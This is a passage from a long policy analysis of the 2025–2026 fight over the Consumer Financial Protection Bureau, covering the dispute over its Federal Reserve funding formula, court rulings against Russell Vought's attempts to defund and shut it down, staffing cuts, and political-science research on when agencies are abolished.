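Supporters of the revenue reading have answers to most of these arguments. The same dictionaries also define earnings as money earned, such as wages, without deducting anything. Dodd-Frank itself uses "earnings" for the interest banks receive on their balances at the Federal Reserve. The profit reading also requires an unusual definition of profit, which subtracts interest but not salaries or rent.

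Their better arguments concern how the Federal Reserve's finances work. The Federal Reserve can still pay its bills after a loss. It records the loss as a "deferred asset", in effect an IOU to itself, and works it off from later income before it resumes payments to the Treasury. Its twelve regional banks send their surplus to the Treasury every week, while the bureau requests money every quarter. Under the profit reading, much of a good quarter's profit might therefore be gone before the request arrived. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, told senators in February 2025 that it had considered the question carefully and that the law clearly still required it to pay the bureau.

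The profit reading also makes the bureau's budget depend on interest rates, which have nothing to do with how many borrowers need protecting. Credit Slips' *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel* (2025), a post on a consumer credit blog, compared this to funding the bureau only when the planets align. It pointed out that the bureau cannot save for lean years, because the formula reduces each transfer by the money the bureau already holds.

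On the wording alone, the dispute is closer than the bureau's defenders usually admit. The argument from "net earnings" is good, and both sides picked the dictionary entries that suited them. But it is hard to believe that Congress went to such trouble to free the bureau from yearly budget fights and then, without anyone mentioning it, made its income depend on the central bank's profits. The Federal Reserve had never read the law that way, though doing so would have saved it money.

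### The money nearly runs out

On 10 November 2025 the government told a federal court in Washington that the bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026. The CFPB said publicly that it "may not legally request funds", which went further than the Office of Legal Counsel had. The office had concluded that the Federal Reserve could not pay and that the director had no duty to ask, but it had expressly left open whether he was forbidden to ask.

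Ten days later Vought told President Trump and Congress that the bureau needed $279.6 million for fiscal 2026 and had no lawful way to get it from the Federal Reserve. He was using the provision for directors who need more than the cap allows. The bureau now had to ask Congress for an appropriation, and the government admitted it did not know whether Congress would grant one. In October Vought had said on a podcast that he expected to close the agency within two or three months.

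The staff union and its allies went back to Judge Amy Berman Jackson, whose March 2025 injunction barred Vought from closing the bureau while their lawsuit continued. She ruled for them on 30 December in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The injunction prohibited a work stoppage by "any other means", and Jackson found that refusing to ask for money was plainly such a means. She objected to the government calling this a "lapse" in funding, since nothing had lapsed and any shortfall would be the intended result of Vought's decision. She also rejected the profit reading, calling it an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune, 2025).

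The government objected, with some reason, that the injunction did not mention funding and that Jackson was adding a new requirement while the order was under appeal. Jackson accepted that it did not mention funding, but replied that nobody could keep staff, offices and a complaint line running without money. Her answer is convincing, but it meant that her ruling would last only as long as the injunction, which the full appeals court was reviewing. In June 2026 that court sent the case back to her for a limited reconsideration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026).

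Vought complied with the ruling. He requested money on 9 January 2026, and the bureau received $145 million within a week, according to Law360's *National Treasury Employees Union, et al v. Russell Vought, et al*.

By then, reading "combined earnings" as profit might not have cost the bureau any money. Former Federal Reserve officials had told Jackson in December that the central bank seemed to be making money again. Its deferred asset shrank from $243.818 billion in early November to $243.700 billion in mid-January, which meant that its income was covering all its expenses, not only interest. The government accepted that the Federal Reserve appeared to have "combined earnings" even on Vought's definition, but would not promise to request money in a future year when the central bank lost money.

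### Two more judgments

That refusal allowed a second lawsuit to continue. Three nonprofit groups, Rise Economy, the Woodstock Institute and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, had sued in California over the funding decision itself. To bring the case, they had to show that losing the bureau would injure them. They cited their use of mortgage data and complaint records that federal law requires the bureau to provide, so the bureau's mandatory duties helped outsiders defend its budget.

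Judge Edward Davila ruled for the groups on 13 March 2026, in *Rise Economy v. Vought*. The government argued that the word "shall" in the formula applies to the Federal Reserve, not the director. Vought had calculated what the bureau needed and published the figure in his letters to Trump and Congress. By the government's account, he had never refused to give the Federal Reserve the number, because nobody there had asked him for it.

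Davila agreed that the statute doesn't say who must contact whom. But he reasoned that the director is responsible for keeping the bureau running, which includes getting the money to do so. He added that every director before Vought had recognised this duty. Mulvaney's request for zero dollars is a possible counterexample, though he had enough in reserve for the quarter, while Vought admitted by November 2025 that he did not.

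Davila also decided that the bureau's director has no authority to define or calculate the Federal Reserve's earnings. This point may matter more than the dictionary argument, because even if "earnings" means profit, the Federal Reserve would have to decide whether it had any, and a director could not use his own reading of its accounts as a reason not to request funding. Davila then held that the phrase itself means revenue. He relied mainly on the law's purpose and the Federal Reserve's practice, since each side could find examples in the rest of Dodd-Frank to support its reading.

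He ordered the bureau to keep requesting money and declined to suspend the order during any appeal. The government appealed. Meanwhile, Vought submitted another request at the end of March, citing Jackson's ruling.

The third decision came from Oregon, where 22 states and the District of Columbia had sued the bureau, Vought and the Federal Reserve's board. The defendants argued that the case was moot because the bureau had already asked for money and received it, according to Orrick's *CFPB and Fed argue funding dispute is moot* (2026). Judge Ann Aiken ruled for the states on 25 September 2026. Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026) reports the ruling and notes that two other judges had reached similar conclusions.

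Aiken went further than either of them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*, she cancelled Vought's decisions and declared that "combined earnings" means gross revenue, with no deduction for expenses. She also declared that the Federal Reserve must transfer whatever amount the director determines is necessary, and that Vought had violated the separation of powers by frustrating a funding system Congress had created. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026) describes the ruling as requiring Mark Paoletta, the acting director, to request the necessary money. The court's docket showed no appeal by mid-November.

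The California and Oregon judgments rest on the funding law, so they could survive even if the appeals court threw out Jackson's injunction. But all three rulings come from trial judges, so a higher court could still adopt the profit reading. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* called the refusal to request money a "now-suspended policy", which seems accurate.

### How Congress reached the budget

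The formula worked as intended for fourteen years. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2017 and 2018, and again from January 2025, but to cut the bureau's budget they had to change a permanent law rather than leave the money out of a yearly spending bill. In late 2025 the formula also gave the union, the nonprofits and the states a legal requirement they could ask a court to enforce. If the bureau had depended on an annual appropriation and Congress had granted none, no judge could have ordered the government to fund it.

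Republicans had never had the votes to overcome a filibuster and replace the bureau's director with a board. But they could lower the cap on its transfers from the Federal Reserve through a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority, because the cap is a budget matter. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee first proposed lowering the cap to zero. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what such a bill may contain, ruled against that, and they settled on 6.5 percent. The bill passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. A permanent source of money therefore protected the bureau from neglect by Congress, but a bare majority could still lower the cap by nearly half.

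The new cap may also leave the bureau short of money, which Vought's refusal to request funds did not do. In a footnote to his November letter, he estimated that the bureau would need $677.5 million in fiscal 2026 to operate at the level he thought Jackson's injunction required. Jackson remarked that nobody had explained why this was so much more than his main figure of $279.6 million. If the larger estimate is anywhere near correct, the bureau cannot lawfully draw enough to operate on its former scale, even under a sympathetic director. In July 2026, Vought urged a House committee to restrict the bureau's funding further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

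The court victories also leave the director considerable discretion over how much to request. Davila ordered the bureau to request the amount "determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary", and Aiken's declaration uses the same standard. Neither judge set a minimum. A director who asked for a small sum and defended it with a plausible budget would be much harder to challenge than one who admitted that the bureau needed money and refused to ask for any. Receiving the money also does not oblige a director to spend it well. During 2025 the bureau paid many employees to stay home on administrative leave.

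A bill the House passed in 2009 would have closed part of this gap. It would have had the Federal Reserve transfer a fixed 10 percent of its total expenses to the bureau, regardless of what the director requested or thought necessary. Congress chose the Senate's more flexible formula, which let a director request more money as the bureau grew but also made it possible to request none, as later happened.

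## Did the statute stop the bureau from being closed?

When Vought refused money in late 2025, it was his second attempt to close the bureau. His first was in February 2025, when he targeted its staff, contracts and offices and came within hours of dismissing most of the workforce. A lawsuit based on the bureau's statute stopped him, and court orders have blocked mass layoffs for nearly all the time since. But no court has made a final ruling on whether judges may prevent an administration from closing an agency this way, and the orders have done little to make the bureau carry out its work.

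### One week in February

On 3 February, Scott Bessent, who ran the bureau for the first days of that month, ordered a pause of the kind new administrations often impose. He told staff to stop issuing rules, pursuing investigations and making public statements unless he approved the work or the law required it. Vought repeated the order on 8 February and extended it to all examinations of firms. Judge Amy Berman Jackson's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, uses emails and testimony to reconstruct what followed.

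Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had already entered the headquarters and gained access to all the bureau's unclassified systems. On 7 February the bureau's homepage disappeared and Musk posted "CFPB RIP".

On Monday 10 February, with the headquarters closed, Vought emailed all staff: "Please do not perform any work tasks." Staff could ask Mark Paoletta, the new chief legal officer, for written permission to do urgent work. Unlike the earlier emails, this one made no exception for work required by law. Researchers stopped calculating a benchmark mortgage rate that lenders need, but Paoletta told them that evening to resume. The office that handles complaints also stopped work, its chief of staff testified.

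On Tuesday the bureau dismissed about 85 probationary employees, and Paoletta ordered more than 170 contracts cancelled, 102 of them in enforcement. By Thursday it had dismissed about 130 fixed-term employees, including the student loan ombudsman, whose post the statute requires. It had also opened a tip line for firms to report bureau staff who were still investigating them.

The main layoff was due on Friday 14 February. A first round would remove about 1,175 posts by abolishing whole offices, and a second would remove the rest 60 to 90 days later. The bureau obtained permission to give only 30 days' notice. The extraordinary circumstance it cited was Vought's own order telling employees to stop work.

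The staff union, the National Treasury Employees Union, had sued on 9 February. Early on the 14th it and its allies asked for an emergency order, and Jackson scheduled a hearing for 2 p.m. The layoff team tried to finish first. "We cannot wait until COB [close of business]," one member wrote to the government's personnel office at 1.44 p.m. The list of people to dismiss went out at 2.27 p.m., during the hearing. But the notices were not ready, and shortly after 5 p.m. Jackson entered an order, agreed to by both sides, that barred layoffs until she could rule.

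### What Judge Jackson found

The government told Jackson that nobody was closing the bureau, and never argued that a president may close an agency that Congress created. It said that new leaders were reviewing the bureau's activities, and that Trump would not have nominated a director if he meant to abolish the job. The chief operating officer, Adam Martinez, supported this account in a sworn declaration that left out the instruction to do no work.

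Employees then filed their own declarations, several under pseudonyms. One described Martinez telling colleagues on 20 February that the bureau would be "wiped out within 30 days". Another quoted a senior executive predicting that it would end up as a room in some other building "with five men and a phone in it". Martinez did not vouch for the second remark, but he testified in court that without Jackson's order the bureau would already have been gone and the damage would have been irreparable. When Jackson asked whether the leadership had shot first and asked questions later, he said that was what it felt like.

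The government's best evidence was a series of emails approving particular tasks, but most of these approvals covered internal matters such as personnel and records. On Sunday 2 March, the day before a hearing, Paoletta also told all staff that they should be doing whatever work the law required. Jackson suspected that he had written this mainly for her to see, and on 3 March managers were still telling examiners not to work. The bureau would revive a cancelled contract only if it could not perform a legal duty at all without it, and not if the contract merely helped staff do the job better.

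On 28 March Jackson found that the defendants had "absolutely no intention of operating the CFPB at all". She issued a preliminary injunction to preserve the status quo while the case continued. It barred mass layoffs and required the bureau to reinstate the people it had dismissed, restore its contracts, give employees either offices or remote access, and keep the complaint system running.

Two weeks earlier, Matthew Maddox, a judge in Maryland, had looked at some of the same events and reached a different conclusion. He refused the city of Baltimore an injunction because he saw no proof of a final decision to defund the bureau, according to ABA Banking Journal. But Baltimore's case was mainly about the bureau's money, and Jackson had heard two days of testimony about its staff and contracts. Her account of the facts has held up well. Even the appeals judges who later ruled against her refused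 to call her findings clearly wrong, as Gupta and colleagues, the union's lawyers, point out.

### How mandatory duties helped outsiders sue

Dodd-Frank's instruction that the bureau "shall regulate" consumer finance is too vague for a court to enforce. The statute's narrower duties were much more useful to the plaintiffs. The bureau must run a toll-free number, a website and a database for complaints. It must also have a student loan ombudsman, publish information about credit cards and interest rates, and maintain several named offices.

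These duties made it easy to show that a shutdown was illegal, because an agency without staff cannot perform duties such as answering the telephone. They also helped outsiders sue, as they later did in the California funding case, because a failure to perform the duties would cause the concrete injury a lawsuit requires.

The Virginia Poverty Law Center sent its legal aid clients to the bureau's complaint line. The National Consumer Law Center used the bureau's data in its legal handbooks. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had arranged for the bureau to help members hit by the Los Angeles wildfires, but the promised materials never came. Eva Steege, a pastor with a terminal illness, wanted help with her student loans so that her family could receive a refund. She died on 15 March 2025, before the problem was solved, and her husband Ted took her place in the case.

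None of them could have sued over an enforcement case that the bureau chose not to bring. Jackson wrote that the president's interest in setting policy would have weighed heavily if the dispute had been about how vigorously to enforce the law or which lenders to examine most closely.

### Notices to 1,483 employees

The government appealed, and on 11 April 2025 a three-judge appeals panel loosened the injunction. The bureau could now dismiss employees if it decided, after a "particularized assessment", that it did not need them to perform its legal duties. Within days it sent layoff notices to 1,483 employees, about 90 percent of the staff, and told them they would lose access to its computer systems the next day. According to Gupta and colleagues, the bureau's chief information officer and chief operating officer agreed that it could not operate for even 60 days under this plan.

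Jackson suspended the layoffs on 18 April because she doubted that anybody had made a real assessment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the leadership had apparently not consulted the heads of offices required by the statute, and people who attended the planning meetings described a focus on numbers. Ten days later the appeals judges restored the full ban on layoffs to avoid a long argument about what counted as an assessment.

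This episode is the clearest test of what mandatory duties achieve by themselves. For about a week, the main limit on layoffs was that the bureau had to keep enough staff to perform its statutory duties, and its leaders decided that roughly 165 people would be enough.

### Can a court review a decision to close an agency?

On 15 August 2025 the panel threw out the injunction by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Neomi Rao, held that the plaintiffs had brought the wrong kind of case, not that Vought could lawfully close the bureau.

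Katsas dealt with the employees first. The Civil Service Reform Act lets federal workers contest dismissals through the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Federal Labor Relations Authority, both of which can order an agency to reinstate workers with back pay. Katsas held that this route is exclusive, so Jackson had no power to hear the union's claims. The union objected that the board might not return anyone to a job that no longer existed. Katsas replied that the union had found only one decision supporting this concern, and that the Supreme Court has treated the system as exclusive even for workers who cannot get review under it.

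The NAACP did have the right to sue, because one of its members had missed out on help. But the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges review only specific, final actions, or order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. Katsas relied on two Supreme Court decisions, from 1990 and 2004, in which environmental groups challenged the government's general management of public land and lost. In his view, the "shutdown decision" was similarly too general. Jackson had needed a two-day hearing to infer it from the dismissals, the cancelled contracts, the surrendered lease and the refused money. He did not think the stop-work email was final either, because it let staff ask for permission and Paoletta had often granted it.

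Katsas wanted each injured party to bring a separate claim. An employee could go to the board, a contractor could sue for breach of contract, and a consumer could ask a court to order the bureau to provide the particular service it had withheld. He also rejected the plaintiffs' constitutional argument, because he saw it as a complaint that officials had broken a statute.

JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump administration to continue layoffs at consumer watchdog* reports that Cornelia Pillard dissented, writing that the president had acted "without any statutory authorization whatsoever". She could not accept that courts were powerless to stop a president from abolishing federal agencies. Gupta and colleagues argued that if Vought had announced the closure in the government's official journal, nobody would dispute that a court could review it. Under the panel's approach, an official could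 avoid review by not writing the decision down.

Katsas had reason to worry that a judge who decides how many people an agency employs, which contracts it keeps and where its staff work is close to running it. But his alternative would have been too slow for this case. On 14 February the leadership needed only a few more hours to send out most of the dismissals. A consumer cannot sue over an unanswered complaint until some time has passed, and by then the people who would have answered it may be gone. One contracting officer estimated that replacing the cancelled contracts would take at least six months. David Noll had predicted that courts would seldom stop officials from sabotaging their own agencies, and the panel's reasoning fits that prediction much better than Jackson's reasoning does.

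The panel had postponed the effect of its ruling while the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing, so HousingWire was wrong when it later reported that the ruling led to the dismissal of about 1,500 employees. On 17 December the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before all its active judges (en banc) and set the panel's decision aside.

### A plan for 556 employees

The full court heard arguments on 24 February 2026. When the government's lawyer said that the bureau was still planning layoffs, Judge Patricia Millett asked whether the court could see the plans. On 31 March the government filed a new plan, which Vought had just adopted, to reduce the staff from 1,174 to 556. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal, for a Limited Remand* (2026) asked the court to let the bureau start carrying it out immediately.

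The motion contains the government's best argument in the case, because the argument does not depend on what happened in February 2025. The government said that the new plan replaced all earlier ones, whatever anyone had intended then, and that the bureau would stay open. Dodd-Frank sets no minimum number of employees and gives the director the power to "fix the number". The government also explained how the smaller bureau would avoid each injury the plaintiffs had claimed.

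| Work | What happened in February 2025 | What the 2026 plan would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint line and database | Most work stopped for 17 days, and 16,000 complaints piled up | 81 employees |
| Student loan ombudsman | The bureau dismissed her | The deputy director would do the job |
| Financial education | Help for wildfire victims never arrived | Most of the office would stay |
| Examinations of firms | Vought stopped them | 77 employees |

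The argument is legally strong, because most of the plaintiffs' injuries disappear if they receive the services they sued over. The government also cited *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court said that an injunction should do no more than the plaintiffs need.

But the plan also shows how little an agency can do and still satisfy a mandatory duty. The statute requires an ombudsman but does not bar that person from holding another job. By August 2026 Paoletta was both deputy director and acting director. If the plan had been in force, the official responsible for helping student borrowers with complaints could have been the man running the agency. The plan's 77 supervision employees would have to cover about 200 of the country's largest financial institutions, as well as mortgage companies, payday lenders and other nonbank firms. In May 2018, under Mulvaney, the division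 that examined and sued firms had 724 people.

The plaintiffs also had reasons not to trust the government's promise. The April 2025 notices had supposedly followed a careful assessment too. In January 2026 the White House listed its order for the bureau "to halt operations" among the year's achievements. The government later told the court that nobody intended to close the bureau. Less than three months after that, in June, a bureau spokesperson told HousingWire that Brian Johnson, the new nominee for director, would "continue the CFPB wind down". But according to Consumer Finance Monitor, Johnson told senators in July that he did not intend to eliminate the bureau, which he called "a creature of statute".

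On 19 June the appeals court refused to let the layoffs begin and sent the case back to Jackson to reconsider her injunction in light of the new plan. The government had asked for this to take 45 days, but the court set no deadline. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) described the order as upholding the injunction, but the court left it in force without deciding whether Jackson had been right to issue it.

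News reports also differed on the size of the proposed cut. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026) put it at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Bloomberg Law's *Trump Taps Capital One's Brian Johnson to Lead Hobbled CFPB* (2026) put it at about half of the remaining staff. Both are reasonable, because a staff of 556 would be 53 percent smaller than the bureau of March 2026 and about two-thirds smaller than the bureau of April 2025.

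In July the two sides agreed that the bureau would hold off on mass layoffs until the Senate confirmed a director or until 3 January 2027. Berry reported that a judge had approved the agreement. The Senate had not voted on Johnson by early December, so the agreement had less than a month left. If Johnson takes over, he could drop the layoff plan. Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels* took his remarks to senators as a sign that he might revisit it. If he drops it, the full court might never rule on whether judges can review a decision to close an agency.

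The bureau may run short of money before the court case is settled. In its March motion, the U.S. Department of Justice said that the lowered cap was $466.8 million for fiscal 2026, and that by the last three months of 2026 the bureau's reserves would no longer cover the extra cost of complying with the injunction. The motion relied on the same $677.5 million estimate that Jackson had questioned. But if that estimate is roughly right, Congress's budget cut could lead to layoffs that the government has so far failed to win in court.

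### What the injunction left alone

The court orders saved jobs but could not stop employees from leaving. The April 2025 count below is an estimate based on the 1,483 notices, which went to about 90 percent of the staff.

| | Employees |
|---|---|
| November 2017, when Mulvaney arrived | 1,633 |
| April 2025 | About 1,650 |
| March 2026 | 1,174 |
| If the April 2025 layoffs had gone ahead | About 165 |
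| If the 2026 plan goes ahead | 556 |

The bureau lost more than a quarter of its staff in the eleven months after April 2025, although no mass layoff took effect. The Associated Press' *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* (2026) describes the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump returned to office. That slightly overstates the case, since the bureau has been undoing the work of earlier directors.

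The injunction did not stop the bureau from abandoning earlier work. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and by October it had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. One was a lawsuit filed in January 2025 that accused Capital One of cheating savings customers out of more than $2 billion in interest. The bureau dropped the case six weeks later on terms that bar it from suing over the same claims again. A future director can rewrite guidance but cannot revive that lawsuit, so in this respect the losses since 2025 are harder to reverse than those of 2018, when Mulvaney mostly brought fewer new cases.

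A statutory duty can remain in force while an agency does less of the work, as the bureau's examinations show. Under Dodd-Frank, the bureau "shall" examine certain non-bank lenders "on a periodic basis", but the law does not specify how often. In April 2025, in the same week as the layoff notices, Paoletta told staff in a memo to halve the number of examinations, concentrate on banks, and leave more of the work to the states. A court could probably order a bureau that had stopped all examinations to resume them, but it would have much more trouble finding a legal reason to object to a cut of half.

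The complaint system came back fastest because its duties are the most specific. Paoletta allowed the complaint office to resume work on 27 February 2025, the day after its chief of staff told the court in detail what had stopped. Software can pass a routine complaint to a bank without much human help, so the system can appear to work normally when it is understaffed. Employees still have to follow up on incomplete complaints, contact companies that have not joined the system, check the quality of the answers, and help people who are about to lose their homes. The law requires "timely" responses, but it would be hard to prove in court that a smaller staff was checking them less thoroughly.

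Vought does not see this fall in output as a failure, because he considers the cancelled cases legally unsound. Paoletta argued in his memo that examinations should be cut because they often duplicated the work of the states and other federal regulators. They may be right about some of the cases and examinations, but that would not explain why the bureau needed to stop all work in February 2025 or dismiss 90 percent of its staff two months later.

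### Did the cuts cost consumers $26.5 billion?

Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, led by Warren, estimate that the changes under Vought have cost consumers $26.5 billion. This estimate comes from opponents of the changes.

Lost refunds can explain only a small part of a $26.5 billion loss in under two years. The bureau had won about $21 billion for consumers by early 2025, or roughly $1.5 billion a year. Most of the loss must therefore come from forecasts of what people would have saved under rules that never took effect, or from harm alleged in lawsuits the bureau had not yet won.

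Two of Rohit Chopra's rules show how much depends on the assumptions. The bureau had predicted that a limit on credit card late fees would save cardholders more than $10 billion a year, and that a limit on overdraft charges at large banks would save up to $5 billion. A Texas judge blocked the late-fee rule in May 2024, while Chopra was still director. The bureau under Vought then sided with the banks challenging it, and the judge struck it down in April 2025. Chopra's bureau might have won the case. Congress cancelled the overdraft rule by resolution in 2025, so legislators were mainly responsible for the loss of those savings.

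Even if both rules had survived, card companies and banks might have recovered some of the money through higher interest rates or other fees. A fair estimate of what Capital One's savings customers lost when the bureau dropped its own case would also subtract the $425 million the bank agreed to pay to settle their class action.

Parts of the estimate could also be too low, because it is hard to estimate the cost of bad practices that examiners would have caught early or of a foreclosure that a caseworker might have prevented. The administration's much larger estimate of what the bureau itself has cost consumers has at least as many problems, because it also depends on guesses about what lenders would otherwise have charged.

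Consumers have probably lost billions of dollars, though a figure as exact as $26.5 billion has no good basis. Most of the loss came from decisions about rules and lawsuits that the statute leaves to the director or that Congress made itself, so Jackson's injunction could not have prevented it.

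## Did the bureau's age and outside support decide its fate?

Federal agencies have a reputation for lasting forever, and for decades political scientists also believed they did. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) tested this belief on 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them were gone. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

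Lewis used a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates how much each circumstance changes an agency's chance of closing in a given year if it has survived until then. The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk was highest, more than tripling, when one party had held both the White House and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now held both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

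The bureau went through a complete reversal of party control twice. Democrats controlled the whole elected government when they created it in 2010, and Republicans did in 2017 and 2018 and again from January 2025. About 4 percent of the agencies in Lewis's data closed in an average year. Even if the bureau's risk was three times that, it had a better than even chance of lasting through all four years of Republican control, so its survival alone is weak evidence that its legal design worked.

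### Was the bureau safer at fourteen than at seven?

Daniel Carpenter, who later studied the fight over Dodd-Frank, and Lewis reasoned in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that an agency's risk of being closed should start low, rise for some years, and then fall. The usual view was that an agency is weakest at birth and grows safer as it gathers allies. Carpenter and Lewis expected politicians to wait at first, because closing an agency is difficult and nearly impossible to undo, and the evidence that it is failing or defying them comes from occasional scandals and disasters. The risk should eventually fall as the agencies that disappointed politicians disappear.

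They tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's list, excluding those meant to be temporary. The risk did rise and then fall, peaking at about five years, although their conclusion mentions twelve. They also estimated the risk separately for each of an agency's first twenty years. The bureau was in its seventh year of operation when Mulvaney arrived and its fourteenth when Vought did, or its eighth and fifteenth counting from the signing of Dodd-Frank. The table converts their estimates for those years into percentages.

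| Year of an agency's life | Risk of closure, compared with the fifth year | Statistically distinguishable from the fifth year? |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 31 percent lower | No |
| Eighth | 34 percent lower | No |
| Fourteenth | 90 percent lower | Yes |
| Fifteenth | 47 percent lower | No |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the bureau was in some danger in 2017 and nearly safe in 2025, the reverse of what happened. But the estimate for the fourteenth year is very imprecise and probably rests on one or two closures. Counting the bureau's age from a year earlier removes much of the effect. The data also stop in 1997, and the two parties have moved further apart since then.

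*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studied programs instead of whole agencies, and looked at cuts and restructurings as well as closures. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the research covered all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. Congress was most likely to kill, restructure or cut a program when its party balance differed greatly from that of the Congress that enacted the program. Program deaths spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration, for example. The theory fits July 2025, when a Republican Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half, but it explains less well what happens when a director attacks his own agency.

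### What the closure statistics miss

Lewis counted an agency as closed if the government's official manual listed it as terminated, unless it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. By that definition, the bureau has survived. Carpenter and Lewis recognized that budget cuts could leave an agency "effectively dead" without formally closing it. They set such cases aside in a footnote, reasoning that these were rare and often led to formal closure anyway.

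Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026) that since February 2025 the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. The bureau had historically started about 29 enforcement actions a year. Between April 2025 and October 2026 it started one, against the financial technology firm Synapse, according to Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026) in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*.

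The auditors also found that 679 employees, or 40 percent of the staff, had retired or left voluntarily, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026). That would leave about 1,000 employees, so people have probably kept leaving since March, when the bureau had 1,174. A study that recorded only closures would miss these departures.

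Age did not save the US Agency for International Development, the main foreign aid agency, either. It was 63 years old when the administration began dismantling it in early 2025, and by July the State Department had taken over what was left.

### What the plaintiffs added

Unions representing the foreign aid agency's staff also sued, three days before the bureau's union did. But a judge let the dismissals go ahead that month, partly because he thought the employees should have taken their complaints to the federal labour boards. The bureau's union later faced the same objection on appeal, but it had sued alongside consumer groups and a student borrower, who were not employees and so could not use those boards.

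When Vought arrived, the union already represented the bureau's staff, and several of the allied groups had used the bureau's data or complaint line for years. That helped them file suit within two days. Any plaintiff who had needed another week would have been too late to stop the first layoffs.

Much the same supporters had opposed Mulvaney in 2017 and 2018 and achieved far less. A New York credit union sued over his appointment, for example, but a judge dismissed the case because the credit union could not show that the appointment had injured it. Vought gave the bureau's supporters grounds to sue in 2025 by stopping work that the statute required, whereas Mulvaney had mostly used his discretion. Better organisation does not explain the difference. The bureau needed both the statute and people ready to enforce it in court.

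### Popular with voters, weak in the Senate

Polls commissioned by consumer groups have generally found that most voters, including many Republicans, support the bureau once they hear what it does. But a voter who needs that description is unlikely to choose a senator on the issue, and a Republican voter who approves of the bureau has plenty of other reasons to vote Republican.

The money at stake for each person is small. *With few legislative days remaining, Republicans in Congress attack consumer protections* (Feltner 2026, for Americans for Financial Reform) cites more than $21 billion in total relief from the bureau, about $19 billion of it from enforcement and $1.7 billion from supervision. Spread over every American adult, that is roughly $80 each, or about $6 a year. Capital One, by contrast, faced a single claim for more than $2 billion, which gave it a strong reason to follow the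 bureau closely.

Legum and his co-authors cite an October 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 44 percent of Americans had struggled to pay for basic necessities in the past year. But voters who worry about rent and medical bills do not necessarily connect those worries with a financial regulator.

Democrats in Congress tried to apply the pressure that voters had not. In May 2026 the Republican-majority Senate rejected their resolutions to restore some of the bureau's policies. Democrats also opened their own investigations. In *Trump Has Sidelined the CFPB. Warren is Fighting Back*, Senate Banking Democrats (2026) listed five, including one into "zombie mortgages", old second mortgages that homeowners believed they no longer owed until a debt collector tried to foreclose. A minority party can write to companies and publish the answers, but it cannot issue subpoenas or give the bureau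 orders.

House Democrats probably helped most by collecting evidence. They requested the GAO report and secured a hearing on 1 December under a rule that gives the minority a day of witnesses. Seth Frotman, Chopra's former general counsel, testified at the hearing. The bureau's inspector general had also reviewed Chopra's record at the request of a Republican subcommittee chairman, Dan Meuser. According to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, the inspector general found that Chopra's bureau had followed the proper procedures. That finding undercuts the charge that the agency was out of control, though an agency can follow every procedure and still adopt policies that its opponents reasonably dislike.

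### Industry wanted a milder bureau more than none

Financial firms gained a great deal from Vought's decisions, but many of them, most clearly mortgage lenders, also depend on the bureau. Its rules specify how mortgage lenders should check a borrower's income and what to print on the forms, and following some of those rules gives them protection from lawsuits. When payday lenders asked the Supreme Court to strike down the bureau's funding, trade groups for mortgage lenders, home builders and estate agents warned in 2023 that throwing out its existing rules could disrupt the whole housing market. Lenders also need the bureau's benchmark mortgage rate, which may explain why Paoletta restored that work so quickly in February 2025.

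A dispute over bank data shows what organised business support can do. In October 2024, the bureau under Chopra finished a rule requiring banks to share a customer's account data, for free, with other companies the customer chooses. Banks sued, and in May 2025 the bureau under Vought agreed with them that the rule was unlawful. Payment apps, budgeting services and cryptocurrency firms had built their businesses on that data, and they lobbied the White House after JPMorgan Chase made plans to charge for access. In late July the bureau told the court that it would rewrite the rule instead of asking the judge to strike it down. The rewrite may still favour the banks, and a judge suspended the original deadlines in October 2025. Still, this is close to what Eric Patashnik's theory predicts, since officials listened to companies that had invested in a policy but not to borrowers.

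The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to senators in December 2026 to express its "enthusiastic support" for Brian Johnson, praising his pursuit of "free-market policies". Paoletta was already running the bureau much as Vought had. A business lobby that wanted the agency to waste away could have left him there, so the letter suggests that the Chamber expects the bureau to last and wants a predictable director.

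### States as a partial replacement

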